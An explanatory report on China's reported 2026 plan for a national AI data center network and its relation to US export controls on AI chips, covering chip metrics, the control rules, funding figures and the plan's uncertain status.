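# China's 2026 national AI data center plan and US chip export controls

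## How do US export controls on AI chips work?

Chinese government agencies were drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years on a national network of AI data centers, according to Bloomberg's *China preparing US$295 bil plan to fund nationwide AI buildout*, published on 9 June 2026. The agencies wanted local suppliers to provide at least 80% of the technology, including AI chips. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the machines that make them. The plan therefore raises the question of whether China can supply the network with its own chips and, if it can, what the US restrictions achieve.

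An export control is a rule that requires a seller to get the government's permission before sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls on AI chips. These rules depend on technical details of the chips, so this section explains the chips before the rules.

### Chips, memory and the firms that make them

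An AI chip is a processor built to do many simple calculations at once. Nearly every calculation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. An AI model consists largely of stored numbers, often many billions, called parameters or weights. Running the model means repeatedly multiplying incoming data by those weights. Chips such as Nvidia's H200 or Huawei's Ascend do this with thousands of small arithmetic units working in parallel.

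Those units sit idle unless numbers reach them fast enough, and fetching a number from memory takes longer than multiplying it. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) eases the problem by stacking memory dies right beside the processor, with thousands of connections between the stack and the processor. Links between chips matter for a similar reason. The largest models do not fit on one chip, so developers split the work over many, and the chips must keep exchanging partial results. If the links are slow, expensive processors sit idle.

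The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) describes how developers train AI models. They first design the model's structure, and at that stage its output is largely meaningless. They then feed it large quantities of data while an algorithm evaluates the output and adjusts the model's weights, step by step, until the output improves. Training the most advanced models requires large clusters of advanced chips.

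Inference, which means running the finished model for users, leaves the weights alone and can make do with far fewer chips at a time, but it leans harder on memory. Take a model with 70 billion weights, each stored in 8 bits, which fills 70 gigabytes. To produce each new word or piece of a word for a single user, the chip has to read all 70 gigabytes. An H200 reads 4.8 terabytes a second, so it can do this about 69 times a second at most, however fast its arithmetic. (Serving many users at once helps, because one reading of the weights then does for all of them.)

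No single company makes an AI chip from start to finish. The American firms Nvidia and AMD design chips but own no chip factories. Foundries make chips to other firms' designs, and TSMC in Taiwan makes the leading AI chips. TSMC depends on machines from a handful of American, Japanese and European suppliers, including the Dutch firm ASML, whose lithography scanners print circuit patterns onto silicon. Two South Korean firms, SK Hynix and Samsung, and the American firm Micron have long dominated high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Packaging, the last main step, mounts the processor and its memory stacks together on one base, and TSMC does much of that too. China has a parallel supply chain, in which Huawei is the best-known designer and SMIC is the leading foundry.

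### Three things to restrict

Finished chips are the obvious target. BIS sets performance limits, and anyone who wants to send China a chip above them needs a license.

A country that cannot buy chips may try to make them, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also controls chipmaking tools and, since December 2024, high-bandwidth memory (HBM). BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) describes production inside China as "another means to obtain" the same chips. The controls include HBM because a Chinese firm with a good processor design still needs memory to put beside it.

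Remote access is harder to fit into export law. A Chinese company can rent chips in a Malaysian data center over the internet, train a model on them and transfer the weights to China without any chip entering the country. Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, told Congress that "physical export controls" did not cover such access, according to Tang's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Lawler's bill to extend the controls to remote access has passed the House. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) knew of the practice by 2023, when its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) cited credible reports of Chinese companies operating data centers abroad with controlled chips and asked cloud providers to comment on possible duties to identify their customers. BIS introduced a license requirement only in November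 2026, covering chips bound for data centers that rent large amounts of computing to Chinese firms, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026).

### Licenses, foreign factories and parent companies

An exporter that needs a license can still ship chips if BIS and other agencies approve its application. The outcome depends heavily on the review standard. Under a presumption of denial, the agencies reject the application unless the applicant can show why they should approve it. Case-by-case review has no default outcome. The 2023 rule set a presumption of denial for chips going to China and a presumption of approval for most other countries where it required a license.

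The foreign direct product rule extends US jurisdiction to certain goods made abroad with American technology, software or tools. Without it, these controls would have little effect, because most of the chips come from Taiwan. For example, if a Chinese firm designs an AI chip and orders it from TSMC, no American company takes part in the sale, but the chip falls under US rules because TSMC's production line uses American machines and software. TSMC therefore needs a US license to deliver the chip if it exceeds the limits. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, each version of the rule applies only to a specific combination of goods, destinations, users or uses. The rule also has little practical force when a Chinese foundry delivers to a Chinese customer, which is one more reason to control chipmaking tools.

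Since November 2023, exporters have also needed a license when the buyer or its ultimate parent company (the firm at the top of the chain of ownership) is headquartered in China, Macau or any other country under a US arms embargo. A sale to the Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company therefore requires a license, wherever the chips are going.

The license requirement for chip sales to Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries fell into doubt in 2025, when BIS stopped enforcing a later rule that had restated parts of it. Quartz (2026) described the issue as whether Chinese AI companies had used subsidiaries in countries like Malaysia to buy advanced processors, including Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, without the required licenses. The law firm Baker McKenzie reported that BIS issued guidance on 31 May 2026 saying the requirement still applied. The requirement may never have changed, but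 some sellers were evidently unsure about it for about a year.

### How the rules measure a chip

BIS measures a chip's speed by its total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-and-add operations, in trillions per second. The formula doubles this rate because the industry counts each multiply-and-add as two operations. The advertised figure on most data sheets already includes the doubling, so in practice one multiplies that figure, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits. Multiplying by bit length puts different precisions on one scale, since a chip can usually do about twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's own example, 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both come to the main threshold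 of 4,800. If the results differ between precisions, the highest counts.

A chip's advertised speed can overstate its TPP. Nvidia advertises the H200 at 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second, but that assumes "sparse" data, in which half the numbers are zeros that the chip can skip. The rule counts only operations on dense data, which halves the figure to 1,979 trillion. Multiplying that by 8 gives a TPP of 15,832, more than three times the threshold. The H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to fit under the 2023 limits, does 296 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second, for a TPP of 2,368.

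| | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|
| Dense 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | 296 | 1,979 |
| TPP | 2,368 | 15,832 |
| Performance density (TPP per mm²) | 2.9 | 19.4 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| Link speed to other chips (gigabytes per second) | 900 | 900 |

Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic silicon, which is about 814 square millimeters for both of these chips. BIS added it in 2023 to stop buyers from getting around the TPP limit with a larger number of smaller chips. Cutting a chip in half halves its TPP but leaves its density unchanged, so a data center chip with a TPP of only 1,600 falls under the strictest controls if its density reaches 5.92. A second band below that covers chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Under the 2023 rule,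 exporters could send these chips to China without a license if they notified BIS and it raised no objection within 25 days. The H20 fell outside this band because its TPP was 32 points short of 2,400 and its density was a few tenths short of 3.2.

TPP leaves out memory bandwidth and link speed, which are in the last two rows of the table. The H20 has 15% of the H200's TPP, which makes it much weaker for training. But it has 83% of the H200's memory bandwidth and the same link speed, so the performance gap for inference, where memory is often the bottleneck, is far smaller than the gap in TPP.

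### What the controls are for

BIS has justified the controls mainly on military grounds. In 2023, it said the first rules restricted exports that would advance China's "military modernization and surveillance efforts." BIS worried that AI models trained on advanced chips could help design weapons, guide missiles, run cyberattacks or speed up battlefield decisions. It also said it had tried not to undercut American technological leadership or interfere unduly with trade.

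By December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was describing the aim of the controls more broadly, and the aim itself may have widened. BIS called China's drive for an "independent and controllable" chip industry, one that does not rely on foreign suppliers, a critical factor in China's goal of a world-class military by 2049. It said the new limits on chipmaking tools were a response to that drive. On that reading, Chinese self-sufficiency is itself part of the threat, and a plan to buy 80% of a national network from domestic suppliers is close to what the controls are supposed to hinder.

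Critics had warned early on that the controls might encourage this. One member of Congress passed on a constituent's prediction that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace American goods. BIS replied in 2023 that it shared the concern about unilateral controls that put American companies at a disadvantage, and that it intended to keep its own controls as focused as possible.

### From the first rules to the H200

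The first rules came out on 7 October 2022. They covered advanced chips, the tools to make them, and work by Americans supporting advanced chipmaking in China. BIS gave industry little warning, and later defended this by saying that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers acquire key tools and stockpile parts.

That version covered a chip only if both its processing speed and its link speed passed a limit. Nvidia responded by selling China the A800 and H800, which had slower links but much the same processing speed. In October 2023, BIS dropped the link-speed test and introduced the TPP and performance density tests described above, after learning that some uncontrolled chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability." It also required licenses for more countries, to make smuggling through third countries harder. Nvidia then designed the H20.

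On 2 December 2024, BIS targeted China's ability to make its own chips. It restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM), added more kinds of chipmaking tools to the controls, and extended the foreign direct product rule to some tools made outside the United States, including tools covered only because they contain chips that require American technology to produce. A companion rule added Chinese firms to the Entity List, which subjects listed companies to extra license requirements.

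The Biden administration's last major step was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. It would have required a license to send advanced chips, or the weights of the most advanced closed models, to any country, with terms that depended on the destination, the quantity and the buyer's security. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. That month, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. Morrison Foerster notes that the form of the replacement was not settled and that most of the old rule remained in the regulations until November 2026.

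US policy on the H20 changed direction within a few months. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell China the H20 or any chip that matched its memory bandwidth or link speed, the two measures on which the H20 was still strong. Nvidia said it expected to lose about $5.5 billion on inventory and commitments. In July the company announced that the government had promised to grant the licenses, and in August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from such sales in China.

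On 8 December 2025 President Trump went further, saying the United States would allow sales to China of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X in return for a 25% fee to the government, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The Bureau of Industry and Security put the policy into a rule in January 2026. The H200 has more than six times the total processing performance of the chip that had needed a special license in spring 2025.

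## What is in the 2026 plan, and how settled is it?

Bloomberg's article on the data center plan appeared five months after the H200 rule and described a plan that would use few Nvidia chips. The Chinese government has not published the draft. Nearly everything known about its terms comes from that one article, whose sources spoke anonymously and warned that details could change. Chinese officials have since talked at length about the larger building program that includes the plan, and their statements about the money are hard to reconcile with Bloomberg's account.

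### The terms Bloomberg reported

Bloomberg named only one of the agencies drafting the plan, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency. According to Bloomberg, the drafters want computing hubs across the country to work as one network and aim to connect them by 2028. State firms such as the telecom carriers China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of the data centers and make sure they are linked.

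Most of the money would come from central government debt and state funds that invest in strategic industries, with bank loans and private capital making up the rest. The debt would include ultra-long special government bonds, which usually run for more than ten years. Bonds that long suit buildings, cables and power lines better than AI chips, which owners tend to replace long before the bonds fall due.

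Bloomberg's sources also gave a larger total of at least 5 trillion yuan, which includes work to integrate the power grid with the data centers. That figure probably covers only part of the planned grid investment, because People's Daily (2026) put grid investment alone at more than 5 trillion yuan for 2026–2030. Adding the data centers would bring the total to over 7 trillion.

The 2 trillion yuan does not include spending by private companies such as Alibaba and Tencent. Bloomberg reported that it was unclear how the national network would work alongside these companies' own data centers. Beijing might require the companies to connect their data centers to the network, or it could rent their spare capacity or let them compete with the network. That choice would help determine whether the 80% target applies to chips that private companies already own.

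Some of these terms are less well sourced than others. Bloomberg attributed the 80% share, the funding and the exclusion of private companies to several people familiar with the matter, but it cited only one person for the carriers' role and the plan's connection to a wider infrastructure program. The sources agreed that the blueprint was still in "early discussions." The sum has some independent support. Trivium China's *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) pointed out that in January 2025 officials had projected about the same investment over five years.

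The NDRC, the Ministry of Finance and both carriers did not respond to Bloomberg's questions. Reuters also contacted the NDRC and the carriers, got no immediate answer, and published a summary of Bloomberg's story. Much of the other coverage was also second-hand, so the number of articles about the plan is little evidence that it has been confirmed.

### What would count toward the 80%?

Bloomberg did not specify whether "at least 80% of technology such as AI chips" would be measured by value or by number of chips, whether it would cover chips alone or all equipment, or whether it would apply to existing data centers.

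A made-up example shows how much this matters. Suppose the agencies spend the full 2 trillion yuan, half of it on AI chips, and buy everything else from Chinese suppliers. A foreign chip costs twice as much as a Chinese one. Existing data centers that join the network already hold chips worth 500 billion yuan, half of them foreign by value. The most that the agencies could then spend on new foreign chips is:

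| What must be at least 80% domestic | Room for new foreign chips (billion yuan) |
|---|---|
| All spending under the plan, by value | 400 |
| New AI chips, by number | 333 |
| New AI chips, by value | 200 |
| New and existing AI chips together, by value | 50 |

The top figure is 20% of 2 trillion yuan, or 400 billion. Everything except the chips is Chinese, so the whole foreign allowance can go to chips, and it covers 40% of them by value. If the rule counts chips rather than their value, one in five may be foreign, and at double the price of Chinese chips, they would take up a third of the chip budget. The bottom figure is small because 20% of 1.5 trillion yuan is 300 billion, and existing sites already hold 250 billion yuan of foreign chips, which leaves 50 billion.

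So the room for foreign chips varies eightfold depending on the definition, even if the 80% figure holds. The number of chips is also a poor measure of who supplies the computing power. If the foreign chips in the example were twice as fast as the Chinese ones, they would supply a third of the computing power while making up a fifth of the chips.

The real allowance for foreign AI chips may be zero. Reuters reported in 2025 that the government had issued guidance telling new data centers that receive any state money to use only Chinese-made AI chips. The plan relies mainly on state money, so if the guidance still applies, the remaining 20% would have to go to other things, such as general-purpose processors, memory or network equipment. That would explain why Bloomberg described the plan as effectively squeezing out Nvidia and AMD, which an allowance of several hundred billion yuan would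 not do. The drafters may instead have meant to loosen the guidance because Chinese factories could not fill every order, and no official has settled whether it still applies.

It is also unclear what counts as domestic. Bloomberg referred to local suppliers, and Huawei is a local supplier even when its processors are paired with South Korean memory. A rule based on where each part came from would be much harder to meet.

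### The Six Networks

Chinese officials have been far more open about the wider program, which they and Chinese media call the Six Networks. On 28 April 2026 the Politburo, the Communist Party's small group of top leaders, called for more planning and construction of six kinds of infrastructure: water networks, a new type of power grid, computing networks, next-generation communications, underground pipelines in cities, and logistics. It also wanted major projects to start where conditions allowed, according to *Key Moves to Secure the Ballast of High-Quality Development* (2026), an article in the Chinese press.

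The program is partly an economic stimulus. Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026) described it as part of an effort to expand domestic demand and stabilize growth. According to People's Daily, the NDRC's preliminary estimate for the six networks and related areas was more than 7 trillion yuan in 2026 alone. For the five years to 2030, the newspaper reported figures of more than 6 trillion yuan for water and about 5 trillion for pipelines, in addition to spending on the grid. The 2 trillion yuan for data centers is one of the smaller items.

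China was building a national computing network well before the Politburo met. In 2022 the government launched a project to move computing work from the crowded east to data centers in the west, where power is plentiful. The five-year plan for 2026–2030 set the goal of a "national integrated computing network" with several tiers of facilities. The government's 2026 work report, its annual statement of priorities, added very large clusters of AI chips and closer coordination between computing and electricity, according to Economic Daily's *Speed Up Building the National Integrated Computing Network* (2026).

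In September, Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026) described the network as "formalized by a top-level decision in April 2026." That decision is evidently the Politburo's, which came six weeks before Bloomberg's sources described the plan as still under discussion, so the article does not confirm Bloomberg's story. The Politburo listed computing with water and power, but its published sentence on the six networks gives no sum for data centers, no domestic share and no date.

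### Government debt or company money?

On 18 June, nine days after Bloomberg's article, NDRC spokesperson Li Chao told reporters that market forces would play a "decisive role" in building the network, with the NDRC providing coordination and policy guidance, according to China Daily's *China to accelerate construction of computing power network* (2026). This statement is weak evidence against a plan that relies mainly on government bonds, because the Communist Party has promised the market a decisive role in allocating resources since 2013 and the state has continued to invest heavily.

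On 31 July, another NDRC spokesperson, Jiang Yi, told a press conference that computing relies mainly on investment by enterprises. Jiang put new direct investment in the computing network at 4 trillion yuan for 2026–2030, twice Bloomberg's figure.

Xinhua's English report said only that the network was expected to receive 4 trillion yuan. The Chinese accounts add that Jiang credited the figure to calculations by "relevant institutions" (Liu Yuanyuan, 2026, *Computing Network to Add 4 Trillion Yuan in New Direct Investment*). For the power grid and the pipelines, by contrast, Jiang spoke of investment that the government intends to make. The computing figure is therefore a forecast that an official repeated, and the state has not committed to spending that amount.

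Both totals can be right, because Bloomberg's figure excludes private companies and Jiang's includes them. The 2 trillion yuan could be the state-led half of the 4 trillion. The two accounts of where the money comes from are harder to reconcile. Jiang's "enterprises" may have included state-owned ones, as the word normally does in Chinese. If the Ministry of Finance sells bonds and passes the proceeds to China Mobile, the servers China Mobile buys might still count as enterprise investment. No official has explained it this way. The drafters may equally have moved away from government debt after June, or Bloomberg's sources may have overstated its role.

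Who pays affects how firmly an 80% target would bind. The state can make Chinese equipment a condition of its grants. If companies pay, Beijing has to regulate or pressure them, and they have more reason to ask for the chip that does the job best.

Jiang promised stronger funding support for the six networks but warned against a headlong rush into computing. Planners should match supply with demand and control costs, according to Securities Times's *4 Trillion Yuan: A Clear Signal on the Computing Network* (2026). Li Chao had also acknowledged that China still faced obstacles in planning and pricing computing and electricity together, and that it needed a breakthrough in how it monitors and schedules computing, China.org.cn reported in *NDRC on Building the National Integrated Computing Network* (2026).

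On 7 September, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology added a third large figure when it published its own plan for the communications sector up to 2030. The plan sets a target of 3.8 trillion yuan for "information infrastructure," according to China Daily's *Connecting nation's computing networks* (2026). This is less than Jiang's estimate for computing alone, although information infrastructure sounds like the broader category. The ministry and Jiang's unnamed institutions must have defined their categories differently, and adding the two figures would count some projects twice.

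The ministry also set a target of 9,800 EFLOPS of "intelligent" computing, the Chinese term for capacity suited to AI, by 2030. (One EFLOPS is a billion billion operations per second.) Neither Bloomberg nor the NDRC's spokespeople had given a capacity target. Xinhua gave the total in June 2026 as 2,185 EFLOPS, up 177% in a year. To reach the target by the end of 2030, capacity would have to grow by about 40% a year, much more slowly than it has lately. The target covers all of China's AI computing, whoever owns it. The figures were published without the numerical precision of the operations, so they cannot be converted directly into a number of chips.

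### Did Beijing bring the deadline forward?

There is no good evidence for the claim that Beijing moved the date for connecting the network from 2030 to 2028. Bloomberg's article of 9 June already gave 2028, as did early retellings such as Tom's Hardware's *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid*.

The date is at least a year older than Bloomberg's article. Under the *Action Plan for Interconnecting Computing Power*, a government program that was public by June 2025, China was to have common standards and identifiers for computing resources by 2026, along with national, regional and industry platforms to connect them. By 2028, it was to have used those standards to link public computing across all or nearly all of the country. "Public" here roughly means capacity that owners offer to outside users, so a company's in-house chips would not count.

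The claim may come from confusion with the end of the five-year plan, since most of the official investment totals run to 2030. The two dates are compatible, because operators could connect the data centers that exist by 2028 and keep building new ones afterward. The 2028 date is also one of the better-supported parts of Bloomberg's account, because the government had set the same year for nearly the same goal in a public document for the older program.

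### The plan's status in December 2026

Since the summer, the computing network has come up at steadily higher levels of government, but without the details that Bloomberg reported. On 11 September Premier Li Qiang chaired a meeting of the State Council, China's cabinet, that "studied" work on the network. The ministers called for an orderly layout, the development and use of key technologies and equipment, and better use of market mechanisms. The official summary, carried in Xinhua's *State Council Executive Meeting: Further Improve Computing Infrastructure* (2026), contains no sum, domestic share or deadline. In such summaries, studying a subject is weaker than approving a plan, and the cabinet did approve a draft regulation on foundations at the same meeting.

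In October the Party's commission for cybersecurity and informatization issued a national plan for digital development up to 2030. According to Yicai's *National Informatization Plan for 2026–2030* (2026), the plan included a line on speeding up the computing network and coordinating it with power and communications.

The closest thing to a finished plan so far is the one for a different network, next-generation communications. Jiang had said in July that the NDRC was working with other departments on a special plan or implementation scheme for each of the six networks. On 17 November the industry ministry, the Cyberspace Administration of China and the NDRC signed the communications scheme, with the State Council's approval. The Cyberspace Administration posted it as *Implementation Plan for the Next-Generation Communications Network* (2026). A short passage on computing, which Yicai summarized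 in *Three Departments: Optimize the Supply of Computing Resources* (2026), provides for large hubs, regional centers and small sites near users, and for a single national platform to monitor computing capacity and assign work to it. The plan's goals for 2030 include a more self-reliant supply chain, but it sets no percentage.

The government appears not to have published such a scheme for the computing network by early December 2026. The plan Bloomberg described may become all or part of that scheme, or it may have changed a good deal in drafting. The published communications scheme is abridged, according to a note at the top. Beijing could likewise approve a computing scheme with an 80% rule and leave the rule out of the public version. A domestic quota would be an obvious thing to omit because it invites complaints from trading partners.

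State media have not treated Bloomberg's story as false. In July, a long article on the state news agency's website, Xinhuanet's *Observations on Building the Computing Network* (2026), quoted an expert's praise for "this plan" and credited Bloomberg with the quotation. This does not confirm the story, but the agency is unlikely to have repeated the quotation if the authorities had objected to Bloomberg's report.

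The plan's funding is also hard to trace. In their public statements in June, July and September, officials did not identify a bond issue, a budget line or a tender as part of the plan. Spending could begin without such an announcement. China Mobile and China Telecom buy servers on their own accounts every year and do not have to label a purchase as part of a national plan, so an outsider would have trouble telling the plan's first orders from routine ones.

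Construction has continued. China's AI computing capacity rose 16%, from 1,882 EFLOPS at the end of March to 2,185 at the end of June. Jiang announced at the July press conference that the first cluster of 100,000 AI chips made entirely in China had gone into service, according to JRJ's *NDRC: Computing Network to Add 4 Trillion Yuan in Direct Investment* (2026). Jiang also said that 60,000 Chinese AI chips were running at a national supercomputing site in Zhengzhou, in central China. In Qingyang, in the northwestern province of Gansu, builders were working on a complex that could supply 108 EFLOPS when complete, about 5% of the national total in June. By September, China Mobile was developing data center parks that draw power on the scale of a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026).

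Little of this can be a result of the plan. A cluster that was running by July must have been in preparation long before June, when the blueprint was still in early discussions. The national totals also include private data centers, which Bloomberg's figure leaves out. The carriers and local governments were already building a national network that included Chinese chips. The plan would add a large amount of state money and a minimum share for Chinese suppliers, but the government has yet to confirm either.

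## Is the plan a response to US export controls?

China was planning the computing network before the US export controls of October 2022, so the controls cannot have caused it. Beijing also wanted Chinese chips long before 2022, and Bloomberg compared the plan to earlier state campaigns to replace American technology, but the controls gave officials and companies much stronger reasons to use Chinese chips. The evidence is mixed on whether the controls changed the speed or scale of the network or of the move to Chinese chips.

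### The network came first

According to *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025), a study for an Estonian think tank, the project to move computing work from eastern to western China, Eastern Data, Western Compute, first appeared in an NDRC document in March 2020. That was two and a half years before the first US controls. Hanso compares the project to earlier ones that moved water, gas and electricity across the country. Gansu province began a pilot in September 2020. In December, the NDRC and three other departments issued guidelines for a national system of data centers, partly to revive the economy, according to *Norms to spur big data collaborations* (Ouyang, 2020). A detailed plan for computing hubs followed in May 2021. In February 2022, nearly eight months before the US controls, the NDRC announced that it had approved eight hubs.

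Officials said the hubs were a response to shortages of land and energy in the east, according to Jin's *China Gives Go-Ahead for Eight Computing Hubs, Mainly in Country's West* (2022). They also hoped to use more renewable power, help poorer regions and encourage investment in the data center supply chain, according to China Daily's *Western regions to gain computing power*. Caixin's *China Unveils Vast Plan to Build Regional Data Center Clusters* (2022) described the project as part of a broad shift in infrastructure spending toward new sources of growth.

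Those motives have lasted. In its June 2026 energy plan, the government treated computing as electricity demand that planners should connect directly to clean power, according to Ma (2026) in *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?*. Ma notes that the largest clusters are in Inner Mongolia and Ningxia, where a large share of the available wind and solar power is wasted because the grid cannot absorb it. In May 2026, a 500-megawatt solar station in Ningxia began supplying a data center over its own line.

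Beijing also wants the network to spread AI through the economy. Officials hope to see more AI in healthcare, transportation and city management, according to Bloomberg. In its five-year plan for 2026–2030, the government promised to lower computing costs for small and medium-sized firms and backed the leasing of computing capacity.

On the day of Bloomberg's report, the Party's newspaper, People's Daily, published a long explanation of the network, *How is China Building a National Integrated Computing Power Network?* (2026). The article covers the mismatch between eastern demand and western supply, the use of green power and cheaper access for small firms, but it does not mention US controls. That omission is weak evidence that the plan is not a response to them, because a newspaper explaining a national project has little reason to discuss what the country cannot buy.

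The network that the NDRC approved in 2022 was not mainly for AI, though. The May 2021 plan, which the Cyberspace Administration helped oversee, assigned the western hubs work such as back-office processing, offline analysis and backup storage. AI became more prominent later. The *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure*, which the industry ministry (MIIT) and other agencies issued in October 2023, emphasized supercomputing and computing for AI.

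The controls were a year old by then, but they are not the only possible cause. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than eight weeks after the first controls, so the two effects cannot be told apart by their dates. ChatGPT is probably the better explanation, because American companies turned to AI data centers at about the same time, and the controls did not apply to them.

### How old is the 2 trillion yuan?

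The research firm Trivium China called Bloomberg's report a "scoop that isn't," because officials had given the same total in January 2025, when the NDRC, the National Data Administration and the industry ministry issued guidelines on data infrastructure. If Bloomberg's number is that old, it can't be a response to later events, such as the US decision to allow sales of the H200. The export controls could still have influenced the plan, because they were already more than two years old in January 2025.

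The two figures also cover different things. The main text of NDRC's *Guidelines for National Data Infrastructure Construction* (2025) contains no investment total and no minimum share for Chinese chips. Most of it is about data: a national catalog, digital identities, and exchanges where companies can trade data securely. Computing is one supporting layer, along with networks and security.

Shen Zhulin, deputy head of the National Data Administration, gave the 2 trillion yuan figure at a press conference. It was based on a preliminary estimate that related projects would attract about 400 billion yuan a year in direct investment, according to *China to Finish Building National Data Infrastructure by 2029* (Zhu, 2025). The Chinese news site Huanqiu reported that the estimate came from the industry. *National data infra design underway* (Fan, 2025) quoted Shen as saying that the guidelines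 would boost "effective social investment," a Chinese term for money from outside the government budget, including from state-owned companies.

Shen was therefore forecasting spending by all investors on a broad category. Bloomberg described a sum for data centers that would come mainly from the state and exclude private companies' spending.

The figure of 400 billion yuan a year also predates January 2025. The state broadcaster CCTV estimated in February 2022 that the new hubs would bring in more than that amount each year for five years, Jin reported, and an official at a center affiliated with the NDRC gave the same number a month later. In April 2022 an NDRC official forecast more than 3 trillion yuan of investment in data centers and related fields over 2021–2025, according to *China plans major hike in big data investment* (Ouyang, 2022).

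| Date | What the figure covers | Average per year (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| February–March 2022 | Computing hubs and data center clusters | 400 |
| April 2022 | Data centers and related fields, 2021–2025 | over 600 |
| January 2025 | Data infrastructure, including networks, computing and security | 400 |
| June 2026 (Bloomberg) | The plan: data centers, excluding private companies' spending | 400 |
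| July 2026 (NDRC) | The computing network, all investors, 2026–2030 | 800 |

The same round number appears for three different things. Bloomberg's sources may have reused an old estimate, in which case the plan might contain little new money, or the match may be a coincidence. Either way, Shen's forecast supports Bloomberg's figure less strongly than the matching totals suggest.

Such forecasts have also been unreliable. The head of the National Data Administration, whom Hanso cites, said that by June 2024 the eight hubs had attracted just over 43.5 billion yuan in direct investment, and more than 200 billion including the further spending it led to. At 400 billion a year, the total would have passed 900 billion by then.

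Trivium's claim that the plan continues existing policy is better supported. The agencies behind the guidelines wanted more central government investment and planned to integrate data networks and computing facilities in 2027 and 2028, which is consistent with Bloomberg's date for connecting the hubs. According to Hanso, the government was already using ultra-long bonds for data infrastructure by January 2025. The guidelines do not include the 80% share for domestic suppliers, which is the part of Bloomberg's account most clearly linked to the controls.

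### Self-reliance in chips before 2022

The Chinese government wanted domestic chips long before the US imposed export controls. In 2014 it set up a national fund for the chip industry, commonly called the Big Fund, which raised about 139 billion yuan in its first round. In 2015 it announced Made in China 2025, an industrial strategy under which Chinese suppliers were to provide 40% of core components and basic materials by 2020 and 70% by 2025. Chips fell far short of those targets. In 2020 factories in China, including foreign-owned ones, produced only about 16% of the chips the country used, by value, according to estimates by the research firm IC Insights. Chinese companies mostly kept buying foreign chips, which were better and easy to get.

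American sanctions then showed how quickly that supply could stop. In 2015 the United States refused to let Intel supply processors for an upgrade of China's Tianhe-2, then the world's fastest supercomputer. A year later China's Sunway TaihuLight took first place, using Chinese processors from a line that engineers had started years before the refusal.

In April 2018 the US Commerce Department barred American companies from selling to the telecom equipment maker ZTE, which halted its main operations within weeks. The ban ended in July after ZTE agreed to pay a large fine. The department put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, and in 2020 Washington used the foreign direct product rule to stop TSMC from making Huawei's chips.

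Beijing responded to these shocks years before October 2022. At a Politburo session on AI in October 2018, Xi Jinping called for keeping the core technologies of AI firmly in China's hands. The Big Fund raised a second round of about 204 billion yuan in 2019. That year the Party leadership ordered government offices and public institutions to replace foreign computers and software within three years, the Financial Times reported.

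The computing hubs were part of this effort from early on. In their May 2021 plan, the Cyberspace Administration and the other agencies called for wider use of server chips, operating systems and databases, under a heading about breakthroughs in core technology. A Chinese white paper from the same year called computing power "a new focus of global strategic competition," in a translation by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. Some local governments were already buying Chinese AI chips. Wuhan, for example, opened an AI computing center with Huawei's Ascend processors in 2021.

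Without the 2022 controls, Beijing would very probably still have built the network, subsidized chipmakers and favored Chinese equipment in government offices. It is less clear whether it would have required Chinese AI chips for at least 80% of a national network that telecom carriers run largely as a business. The 2021 hub plan set no such share, and Chinese technology companies were still buying Nvidia's best processors at the time. Under Made in China 2025, Beijing had already set a high target and missed it while buyers had better options.

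The answer depends largely on which controls are counted. The measures against ZTE and Huawei were also export controls, and they did much to turn self-reliance from an industrial goal into a security goal. Attributing the demand for Chinese chips to US export controls in general is therefore easier to defend than attributing it to the October 2022 rules alone. China's drive for an independent chip industry has also influenced US controls, since BIS cited it as a reason for the December 2024 restrictions.

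### What the controls changed

Three weeks before Bloomberg's report, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang toured data centers in Beijing, Hebei and Inner Mongolia. He called for self-reliance and said that Chinese hardware and software should go from "usable" to truly "easy to use" as soon as possible, according to the translation in Trivium China's *Ding Xuexiang tours data centers to push compute buildout* (2026). For a senior official, this was a frank admission that customers do not yet find Chinese products good enough. Trivium also noted that Inner Mongolia plans to invest 731 billion yuan in computing, and doubted that the region was counting on Nvidia chips.

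The tour shows that the leadership wants the network to run on Chinese technology, but it is weaker evidence of why. Chinese leaders have called for self-reliance for years. According to Xinhua's *Chinese vice-premier calls for accelerating national integrated computing network* (2026), much of what Ding said was about other topics, including electricity supply and matching computing capacity to demand. Ding does not name the US controls in either account of the tour.

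Hanso sees another Politburo session on AI, held in spring 2025, as a likely response to Washington. The session emphasized self-sufficiency in hardware and software, and the timing fits because the United States had just restricted the H20 chip. But Xi had made a similar demand for self-sufficiency at the 2018 session, so the controls can explain at most a change of emphasis.

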